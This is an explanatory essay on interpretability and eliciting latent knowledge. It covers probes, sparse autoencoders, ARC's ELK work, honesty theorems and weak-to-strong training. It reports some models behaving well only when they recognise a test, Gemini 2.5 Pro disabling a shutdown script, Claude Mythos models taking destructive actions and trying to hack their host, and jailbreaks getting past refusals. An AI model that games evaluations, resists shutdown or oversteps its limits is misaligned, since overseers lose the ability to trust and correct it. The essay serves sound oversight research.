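Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias two thousand times. Either the first or the second thousand tosses are enough to estimate the bias closely, and anyone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the second thousand from the first. The bias is therefore a natural summary of the two sets of tosses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if two agents make the same predictions and one of them uses a natural summary, that summary is a function of whatever hidden variables the other uses to account for the connection between the two parts of the data. This function translates the second agent's variables into the first agent's summary, and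 if the conditions hold only approximately, so does the translation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the translation is simple or that training will find it.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. Using captioned pictures, they checked whether items that a vision model places close together are also close together in a language model. Larger and better language models agreed more with vision models. The agreement was still only about 0.16 on a scale up to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a lot.

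Later results support a limited version of the claim that different models organize information in similar ways. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the text representations of different models without any matched examples, which would hardly be possible if the models arranged texts in unrelated ways. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some common similarity scores rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but different models still tended to place the same items near each other.

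Shared concepts would make ELK easier. If the SmartVault's predictor already has something close to the human concept of a diamond, the direct translator can be simple, and training might find it more easily than the human simulator. But, as Burns accepted, a model that predicts human writing will also represent what people believe. And if two models represent the same captions as similar, that is only weak evidence that they share a direction for truth.

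Nanda's expectations are in between. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called linear representation one of the field's deeper principles and expected it to hold in larger models and new architectures. But he would not be surprised if a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering, represented deception quite differently from an ordinary language model. If he is right, overseers can reuse their methods on each new generation of models but have to recheck every probe.

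### From full understanding to useful tools

When Nanda entered the field, around 2020, he hoped researchers might come to understand everything important inside a model. He was encouraged when he studied the weights of a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks) and discovered that it had learned an algorithm based on Fourier transforms.

By May 2025 he was arguing that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He still considered a model's outputs weak evidence about its intentions, but he now thought that people who relied on internals were overlooking equally serious problems with that evidence. Researchers might find signs of deception in a model, but to show that it contained none, they would have to know that they hadn't missed any. He didn't expect any other method to give such assurance about a superintelligent system either. In the 80,000 Hours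 interview, recorded that July, he said he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal".

Part of the reason was that even simple behaviour turned out to be untidy. A model asked which sport Michael Jordan plays looks up the fact, but it probably also has a tendency to say "basketball" after the word "Jordan", and another to name popular sports. A complete explanation would have to cover all of these. Researchers can also misread a successful intervention. Nanda gave the example of an experiment in which David Bau's group edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower, as if the edit had replaced the old fact. Later work suggested that the edit had only overpowered the old fact without removing it. If a prompt mentioned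 the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome".

The other disappointment was the sparse autoencoder, which was the field's main hope for separating features in superposition. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε,

where each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ is how strongly it is active, and ε is whatever the list fails to capture. Ideally each direction stands for one concept and ε is negligible. In practice ε stayed large enough to matter, and a feature that sits there is missing from any list an overseer could check.

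Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on this method. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025), the team tried to shrink the error without knowing how small it needed to be. It also predicted that classifiers built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, which was mostly wrong. In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety, test its work on measurable tasks and try the simplest methods first.

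Nanda and colleagues' leading example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found a misalignment rate of 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. When they subtracted this difference during the tests, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this single pair of prompts. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the subtracted vector might contain some concept related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would cause the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but they don't think this happened.

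Sometimes the team didn't need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script meant to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected it was confused about whether to prioritize finishing its task or allowing the shutdown. When they added a sentence to the prompt giving shutdown priority, the model always complied.

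### Why Nanda became a convert to probes

Nanda lost faith in understanding models and at the same time became, in his words, "a big convert to probes". The two are compatible because probes don't depend on full understanding. They require labelled examples and a feature that the network represents simply, and researchers don't have to understand the rest of the network to use them. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that sparse autoencoders are good for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, linear probes and simple steering do better.

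In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described an experiment on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The models often helped with the harmful request, even though their activations still represented it as harmful. The jailbreak had stopped this information from leading to a refusal, but a probe reading an earlier stage of the computation could still detect it. The interviewer quoted a detection rate of 99.9%. Nanda replied that the figure would impress people more than it should, because hardly anyone had yet tried to defeat such a probe.

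Probes also need little extra computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes could match monitors built on medium-sized language models with about a millionth of the computation. This makes it practical for a company to run them on every conversation.

### Critics of the old aim and the new one

Some critics had doubted the original aim long before Nanda did. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) argued that almost anything people want from interpretability is easier to get without it. He thought enumerative safety was doomed because features are not dangerous in themselves. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a model that would use one or to a model that recognises them in photographs. Segerie also quoted Evan Hubinger, an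 alignment researcher, who argued that a deceptive model need not be reasoning about deception, because a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power doesn't need a plan for it, just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't need a plan for the jungle.

When Segerie later reviewed his claims, he still couldn't name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task. But he now thought it was too strong to say that auditing for deception was out of reach, and he was very surprised by how well simple probes had worked on models with deliberately implanted bad behaviour. He and Nanda had started from opposite positions, but both ended up more impressed by probes than by attempts at full understanding.

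In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the old aim of full understanding. He compares simple tests to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. He also argues that future systems will differ from current ones, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. As evidence of progress, he notes that a 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while his team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team does this in small models trained specially to be easy to interpret, and Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures. One commenter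 replied that AI systems inherit much of the world's detail, so no person could hold a full explanation of one in their head.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to how Nanda's team now chooses its problems. Commenting on the team's announcement, he argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Darwin or Newton trying to do so. He had made much the same objection to Segerie in 2023. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) adds that if research has to beat simple methods on a task, the work that does so will survive whether or not it helps anyone understand how the model works. Nanda and colleagues agree that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but think too much of the field already does.

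Gao's point about future systems seems the most serious for oversight. A probe can work for years without anyone knowing why, then fail without warning. This is a reason to want full understanding, but it doesn't make full understanding easier to reach.

### How laboratories use internals now

Google now runs probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain what they had to change first. A basic linear probe scores every token and takes the average,

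score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the activation at token j and n is the number of tokens. Suppose that ten tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score 0. The average is then 0.005, and the harmful passage disappears in the harmless text around it. One of the new designs uses the highest-scoring tokens instead, which made it more accurate on long prompts.

The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Gemini the 8% of cases where the probe's output was least certain reduced errors further, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Nanda had wondered how probes would hold up under attack, and Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

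Reflection AI built a similar monitoring probe for its Beam model. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model reading the text. The comparison may favour the probe, because a language model labelled both the training and test data by the same procedure. When the researchers replayed earlier attacks on Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but those attackers were not trying to get past the probe.

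Neither monitor depends on a single direction. The Beam probe has about 350,000 parameters and a memory updated at every token, and Google's best designs are also non-linear. The monitors show that information about misuse is easy to extract, but not that it is organized as neatly as Nanda's work on Othello suggested. They also detect harmful requests and harmful help, which people can label, rather than any hidden aims the model might have.

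Anthropic uses internals for that harder purpose, mostly in investigations before release. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from the model's training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card, the system flagged transcripts in which some feature was unusually active. In one, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. In a later card, for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

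One experiment with Mythos Preview supports Segerie's point about dangerous features. *The Story So Far*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 overview of interpretability methods, describes how Anthropic studied cases in which the model tried to hack the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise what it shouldn't do.

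## The view that finding representations leaves the hard problem unsolved

Burns and Nanda both hoped that researchers could find the right representations inside a model. In its 2021 report on ELK, ARC assumed that the SmartVault's predictor represents the theft of the diamond, and asked how to train a reporter that would reveal it. The Othello result and similar later results therefore supported one of ARC's premises but did not address how to train such a reporter.

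### The world model ARC assumed

Christiano and colleagues made the predictor's world model about as explicit as it could be. In their main test case, it is a Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes are facts about the world and whose arrows show which facts depend on which. A node might stand for whether the diamond is in the room, or for the voltage on a wire. Given the opening of the video and the planned actions, the predictor computes probabilities for everything else and outputs the rest of the video. If it predicts a picture of a diamond because a robber is about to tamper with the camera, those probabilities have to reflect the tampering.

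The people who label the training data have their own Bayes net, with different nodes from the predictor's. One of their nodes might be the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and sets the human node to match. The human simulator fills in the human nodes from the video and the actions alone.

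Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks are much messier than this. But they didn't expect the mess to make honest reporters easier to train, so they wanted a method that at least worked in the tidy case.

### A builder and a breaker

ARC's method was a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The situation can be improbable as long as it is possible. But the failure has to be blatant, meaning that the model understands the question and knows its answer is plainly wrong. If the breaker succeeds, the builder has to propose something else.

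ARC had two reasons for setting such a severe standard. A method that works on human-level systems might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. ARC could also test many ideas on paper in the time one experiment would take. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution meeting this standard exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

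One of the builder's proposals is to penalise complexity. If the labels contain no errors, the translator and the simulator have the same loss on the training questions, so any added penalty decides between them:

total = loss on the questions + λ × complexity of the reporter,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world and a procedure for reasoning with it. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, which sounds much shorter.

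The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. This makes the translator longer but not the simulator, which depends only on the human model. Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator would fill 1,000 pages and the translator for a small predictor would fill 50. The penalty then selects the translator. But if a larger predictor represents the world as physical fields instead of solid objects, the translator might need a long definition even to answer "How many people are in the room?" If it grows to 2,000 pages, the penalty selects the simulator.

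Christiano and colleagues conceded that the physics example wasn't very realistic. They had more hope for a penalty on computation, because the translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. They described a counterexample to this penalty too, but couldn't rule out that some clever set of training questions would get around it.

Christiano and colleagues also considered comparing a reporter's answers across many situations and penalising inconsistencies, an idea close to the one behind CCS. The breaker replied that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent. They suspected that there is always some way to do this, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. The probe for even numbers of words, which was later proved to satisfy the CCS losses, is a simple instance of the same problem.

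### When the model's concepts differ from ours

The builder can also try to improve the labels. Suppose one person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then labels what really happened. If the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of, the operator knows that she used number 9, while an observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer is now penalized in training. But a reporter that simulates a person who checks all hundred still answers every training question correctly. It fails only later, when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

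The builder next suggests having AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, may produce some knowledge with less compute than any process that also explains it. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less compute than training one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. This matters because ARC wanted a method that adds only a little to the compute needed for training.

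Finally, the builder suggests that people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best. That model may have no node for "diamond" or "robber", so people could predict the video very well and still not know whether the diamond was there. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes how such a mismatch could produce a human simulator even without any mistaken labels. The simplest way to translate between the two models may be to have the AI's model generate a video and then ask what state of the human model would explain it, which gives a misleading translation when the video is misleading.

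The Othello network is a mild, real example of such a mismatch. It recorded pieces as "mine" and "theirs", while researchers had looked for black and white. Once Nanda knew this, translating was trivial. ARC worried most about mismatches with no such short explanation. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues thought language models might think mostly in human concepts, or might do some of their thinking in ways that are "quite alien". The natural abstraction hypothesis is in effect a bet on the first possibility.

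### Christiano's reply to Burns

When Burns presented CCS a year later, Christiano's reply was more hopeful than ARC's method might suggest. He wrote that if a network represents truth linearly, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has only 4,097 adjustable numbers. Working out which answer would look right to a person should normally take far more, so even a crude preference for simplicity would favour the honest reporter.

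He put the chance that honest reporting is the simpler option at better than even, at least for some time past human level. In his view this mattered more than whether a method used labels, since ordinary supervised training with a penalty on complexity needs almost the same assumption. Honest reporting wins if

complexity of "report the truth" < complexity of "give the answer with the lowest loss".

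Both sides of this inequality are properties of a particular trained network, so experiments can help test whether it holds. ARC's breaker needs only one possible predictor for which it fails, while Christiano was estimating the odds for the models people would actually build. The two are compatible. He said that it would be rather crazy if all of Burns's suggestions failed, and that focusing on such failures was more a choice of method.

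Christiano's doubts concerned knowledge that people don't have. A language model learns from human sentences, which is a reason to expect it to represent whether such sentences are true. It was much less clear to Christiano why a model that understood something people don't would store it in a form that matched an English sentence. He was therefore interested in whether methods like CCS would work on networks that play Go, which haven't been trained on many true sentences. Burns guessed that future models would represent truth much as the models of 2022 represented sentiment, which is easy to read.

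The argument from simplicity has a gap, at least for language models. ARC assumed that the human simulator must include its own model of human beliefs. A language model already has something like one, because it has to predict what people write. If "people would say this is true" is also a direction in its activations, a probe for it is as simple as a probe for truth. Christiano expected stricter consistency checks to rule out anything simpler than a full calculation of what looks true, but the checks in CCS didn't do this. A linear representation of truth would therefore rule out the complicated ways of cheating, but researchers would still have to show that the direction they found wasn't the one for human opinion.

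### Optimising against the reporter

Burns was happy to rely on whatever helpful structure trained networks have. A commenter in the same discussion objected that a method that relied on such incidental properties would probably fail under optimisation against it. Developers might train a model directly against the reporter's answers, which the commenter considered the important case, or the model might manipulate its own thoughts to evade the reporter. The commenter still thought a fragile method could be a useful check on other techniques, provided nobody optimised against it too hard.

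Burns agreed that his proposal wasn't robust in this sense, but it didn't bother him much. He considered the version without optimisation a natural part of the problem and easier to work on. Solving that part alone might give people something like a trustworthy superhuman oracle, which could help with the rest of the problem.

Burns's reply is convincing for an oracle that answers a researcher's questions, but it doesn't extend to the SmartVault, which optimises against its reporter even if nobody trains it to. Suppose the reporter wrongly approves one plan in a million. If the vault considers a billion plans, the reporter will approve about a thousand bad ones. If those plans also score well on everything else, the search will tend to choose them. The oracle puts much less pressure on the reporter because it doesn't search for plans the reporter will approve.

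### The weather reporter

The impossibility theorem Friedl and colleagues published in June 2026 concerns feedback on what a model does. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for the decisions an agent makes and the utilities it is trained to maximise. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent sees that variable when it decides.

Their main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, together with a question, and gives an answer D. Let Y be whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, but nobody records it, so part of the diagram is

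Y → measurements → D.

No arrow runs from Y to the reward, because the developers can't check whether an answer about sunshine is correct. A variable is observable for someone who sees it directly and latent for everyone else. Sunshine is latent for both the developers and the reporter, but the reporter may be better at inferring it. More data alone wouldn't always help the developers. In another of the paper's examples, a drone and its operator receive the same laser-scanner readings, but only the drone can interpret them.

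An answer is truthful if D = Y. It is honest if it is the value that the agent itself considers most probable:

D = the y with the highest P_A(Y = y | what the agent observes),

where P_A stands for the agent's own probabilities. A reporter that gives sunshine 60%, rain 20% and fog 20% is honest if it answers "sunshine", even if the day was in fact foggy.

Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide under two conditions. First, what the agent observes must settle the question, so that a perfect model of the world would give the right answer a probability of 1. Second, the agent must be capable enough. The proof relies on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under every change in its environment must have learned a nearly correct causal model. For example, a wind gauge might jam and always show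 "no wind". If the reward depends on the actual wind, a capable agent that learns of the fault stops relying on the gauge. As the agent's performance approaches the best possible, the probability it assigns to the right answer approaches 1. Once this probability is above one half, the right answer is the agent's best guess, so the honest answer is the true one.

So developers who could reward true answers everywhere would also be rewarding honest ones. In practice they reward answers that an evaluator judges to be true. Let E be the evaluator's best guess. Two goals are then possible:

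- answer Y, what is actually the case
- answer E, what the evaluator will conclude

If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, E and Y always agree there, so an agent that is optimal for one goal is optimal for the other. In the weather example, suppose the developers judge sunshine from temperature and rainfall, and this always works where they train the reporter. They then use it somewhere with cold, bright winters. The developers see a low temperature and conclude that the sun wasn't shining, while the reporter correctly infers from the wind that it was. An honest reporter answers "yes" and one that learned to predict the developers answers "no", even though both had perfect scores in training.

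The theorem follows because, if a training method could produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it could produce the one that predicts the evaluator. The evaluator's mistakes during training make the problem worse only if the agent can learn to predict them. If the evaluator errs at random, training may still reward honesty on balance, but if the evaluator always mistakes haze for cloud, the agent learns to report haze as cloud.

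### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on the condition that the training method is "indifferent" between capable agents, which the paper defines as meaning that, for all the developers know, training could output either one. The abstract omits this condition and states that no training strategy based only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. The condition makes the result less surprising, because it is then close to saying that if training might produce either agent, it might produce the wrong one. The proof adds that the wrong agent is among the candidates even when every label is correct.

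The theorem rules out a guarantee that training will produce an honest reporter, but it doesn't establish how likely one is, so it is compatible with Christiano's forecast. Gradient descent may well favour simple solutions, and if reporting the truth is simpler, training may usually produce honest reporters. But developers who only suspect this still don't know which reporter they will get. To overcome the theorem's limit, they would need evidence that their training favours honesty.

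Several other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in reality. The agent uses the same variables as the developers, which rules out ontology mismatch. It is never wrong about what it directly observes, and the questions are only about the values of variables.

The result about when honesty and truthfulness coincide and the one about predictable mistakes also require that the agent's decision not influence anything else that affects its reward. This fits a weather reporter, whose answers don't change the weather, better than it fits the SmartVault, where the reporter's answers help determine which plan the vault carries out. The theorem about an evaluator who is perfect in training doesn't need this restriction.

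### Whether access to internals gets around it

Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from interpretability to future work. Their definitions suggest that it matters a good deal how developers use it.

Suppose developers reward the weather reporter whenever its answer agrees with a truth probe. The evaluator in the theorem doesn't have to be a person, so the probe becomes the new E. If the probe is accurate throughout training but fails elsewhere, the reporter may learn to predict the probe's output instead of the weather. A probe that is right in more situations than the developers are would still be an improvement, but the same argument applies to it.

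Developers could instead use the network's internals to choose between reporters that behave identically. They might check whether an answer depends on the network's estimate of the sunshine or on its estimate of what the developers will think. This would give them a reason to expect one reporter over the other, so training would no longer treat the two reporters alike and the theorem wouldn't apply.

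ARC's breaker had already attacked a proposal of this type, in which the builder penalises reporters that rely on late stages of the SmartVault predictor's computation. The penalty is meant to fall on the human simulator, which needs the predicted video, the last thing the predictor computes. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone.

The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A bad reporter can stop at the first proof that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so. It finishes earlier than the honest reporter, so the penalty favours it.

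Even if no real network would learn this rule, the example shows that using early information is a different property from reporting the truth, and a check on internals could fail because it doesn't distinguish them. Whether it fails in practice depends, as Christiano's inequality does, on which networks training produces.

### Where ARC went next

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first asked other people for ideas. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from January 2022, listed the features of the world that had made earlier approaches fail. An entry had to work when all of them held at once, or argue that some were impossible. According to *ELK prize results*, published that March, most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and ARC had underestimated how much they would converge. It grouped about 90% of them into families by the counterexamples they ran into. One popular idea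 was to train a reporter whose answers are useful to a second AI. Those who proposed it included Vikrant Varma, who later helped show that CCS could find the wrong feature.

By the end of 2022 ARC was focusing on the reasons behind a model's predictions. Christiano and colleagues had briefly raised this idea in the original report, noting that the translator and the simulator might both give consistent answers, but for different reasons. They expected any attempt to define "reasons" to run into old philosophical problems, but thought that having two specific reporters to tell apart offered a new way to approach them.

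ARC developed the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Normally the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because there is one in the room. When someone has tampered with the camera, it forecasts the same picture for a different reason. If researchers could explain the normal forecast, they could flag any case that the explanation didn't cover.

ARC wanted a mechanistic explanation of why the model predicts that diamonds tend to stay where they are. Such an explanation starts from the model's weights and the kinds of input it receives, and shows why they produce this pattern of predictions. It isn't enough to say that the model was trained to match reality, where diamonds do tend to stay put. A mechanistic explanation wouldn't have to identify which part of the model represents "diamond", so it might avoid the ontology mismatch that had made the earlier proposals fail.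 But it would show only that a prediction had an unusual cause, which could be harmless.

Christiano (2022), in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, considered a toy case based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Gliders are small patterns that travel across the grid. He published two more posts that December, "Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?" and "Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?" The plan works only if the answer to both questions is yes, because a flag is only as reliable as the explanation behind it and the test for when that explanation applies.

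ARC had hoped that by the end of 2022 it would either be well on the way to solving ELK or understand clearly what made it so difficult. Instead, it had a new approach with hard problems of its own. In spring 2025 David Matolcsi published three essays on obstacles in ARC's agenda, covering the problems of finding the explanations, using them to detect anomalies, and estimating the probability of very rare behaviour.

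## The view that honesty training can draw on knowledge already present

While ARC worked on explaining predictions, other researchers kept to ordinary training and hoped that a model's existing knowledge would make honesty easy to teach. Teaching a model from scratch which medical claims are true would take many reliable labels. If the model already represents this, training only has to connect that representation to its answers, and a few imperfect labels may be enough.

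Suppose a person labels 1,000 claims to train a model and gets 100 wrong at random. The model would have to memorise the 100 mistakes to match every label. The rule "say what is true" matches the other 900 and may be much simpler. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which neural networks learn simple functions earlier in training than complicated ones. A model might therefore end up more accurate than the person who trained it if, as Christiano hopes, honest reporting is simpler than the alternatives.

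But if all 100 mistakes are popular myths, a human simulator would match every label. The argument works best when the mistakes have no pattern that the model can easily represent.

### Steering answers towards the truth

The least invasive way to connect a model's knowledge to its answers leaves its weights unchanged. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which shares several authors with the Othello paper, used questions with answers that people had marked as true or false to find attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and directions related to telling the truth. It then shifted the model's activations along those directions while the model wrote its answers. The paper tested this on LLaMA, an early Meta model, and on two chat models derived from it. *Representation Engineering* (2023) developed a broader set of methods for reading and changing representations,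 and reported the best results at the time on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

TruthfulQA marks popular myths as false, so a direction that improves the answers probably doesn't represent popular belief. It could still represent what a well-informed person would say rather than what is true, since well-informed people wrote the labels. These two possibilities would lead to different answers only on questions that such people get wrong, and the labels can't be used to tell them apart on those questions.

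### Weak supervisors and strong students

By December 2023 Collin Burns was working at OpenAI on a different test of the same idea. Nobody had a superhuman model to supervise, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) Burns, Izmailov and colleagues had a small model supervise a large one. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) summarises it, the design has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
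2. Have the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tune a large model on those labels. This gives the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Fine-tune the large model on correct labels instead, which gives the strong ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

For example, if the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the large model trained on the small model's flawed labels scores 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A large model that only matched the small one would have a PGR of 0, and one that reached the ceiling despite the flawed labels would have a PGR of 1.

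With labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks. Burns and colleagues then changed the training loss so that the student could disagree with its teacher:

loss = (1 − α) × (mismatch with the weak label) + α × (mismatch with the student's own best guess).

This raised the recovery to nearly 80%, and Burns and colleagues describe the result as close to GPT-3.5's performance. The methods did much worse at reward modelling, where the model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. That is the task closest to how developers train chatbots. None of the methods worked in every setting, and Burns and colleagues call them proofs of concept.

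The large model's existing knowledge seems to explain a good part of the gains. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that the gains also appeared under linear probing, which keeps the large model's representations fixed and only trains a way to read them. Burns and colleagues also tried first training the large model on task-related text without labels. Harris and colleagues report that this reliably improved recovery, as one would expect if it made the relevant concepts more prominent.

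The small teacher model may also contribute knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that a student with 60% accuracy, trained by a teacher with 70%, could reach 75% because the two models have different knowledge and the student ends up with some of both. If so, some of the recovered gap comes from knowledge the student did not already have.

The experiment is also easier than the real problem in an important way, because the weak supervisor's errors would have been hard for GPT-4 to copy. Its training did little to reward learning what mistakes a GPT-2-sized classifier makes. When people are the weak supervisors, the student may copy their errors much more easily, because it has learned to predict what people write.

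A later attempt achieved much higher PGRs. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. One of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trained a CCS probe on the strong model and gave more weight to examples where the probe agreed with the weak teacher.

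These results are less encouraging for honesty than they look. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the labels still guided their choice of method. Nobody could choose a method this way for questions without known answers. In the maths tests, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, a pattern that has nothing to do with the weak labels or the student's hidden knowledge. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge properly, since they had tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences.

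### Labels that predict one another

Anthropic's unsupervised elicitation trains a model without a supervisor, on labels the model generates itself. Wen and colleagues use an algorithm called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another.

Their own example has four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
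3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Logically, exactly one of the first two claims must be true, and exactly one of the last two, which leaves four possible labellings. Marking 2 and 3 as true is consistent but odd, because the label on 2 would not lead someone to guess the label on 3. Marking 2 and 4 as true is better, since each label makes the other likely. The labels fit together just as well when 1 and 3 are marked as true, and the CCS losses would not distinguish this labelling from the correct one. But a pretrained model assigns it a lower probability, because the model has already learned to associate "harmless" with honesty.

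ICM scores a set of labels D by

U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

The sum, called mutual predictability, measures how confidently the model predicts each label yᵢ from the other labelled examples in its prompt. The second term stops the model from giving every example the same label, which would be very predictable. There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most likely label, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck with poor initial labels.

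The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3 models. The supplied labels are the benchmarks' correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each label is one person's judgment.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
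| Guessing which blogger is male | not reported | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The blog task comes closest to what alignment researchers want, because people are bad at it. Five annotators averaged about 60% accuracy, so the model drew on something its human supervisors couldn't have taught it.

Wen and colleagues also labelled 5,000 comparisons with a faster version of ICM, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant's average score matched that of one trained with Anthropic's own human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

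ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. Human labels can teach a model things it doesn't know, and a Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained with 5,000 of these labels beat its unsupervised counterpart on average. People still need to check whether the model has understood a concept as they meant it.

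### How much of the gain comes from the algorithm

In early 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including Fabien Roger, tested which parts of ICM mattered. They first tried a prompt containing a few examples with random labels. This alone closed 53 to 93% of the gap between the model's unaided answers and its answers after many correctly labelled examples. When they also fed the model's predictions back in as new examples and removed contradictions, they closed 83 to 100% of the gap.

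Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the model can learn from them only what kind of task it has been given and how to reply. These results therefore support the idea that the knowledge was already there. They also make ICM's scores less impressive, because on these benchmarks the model mostly needed to be told what was being asked.

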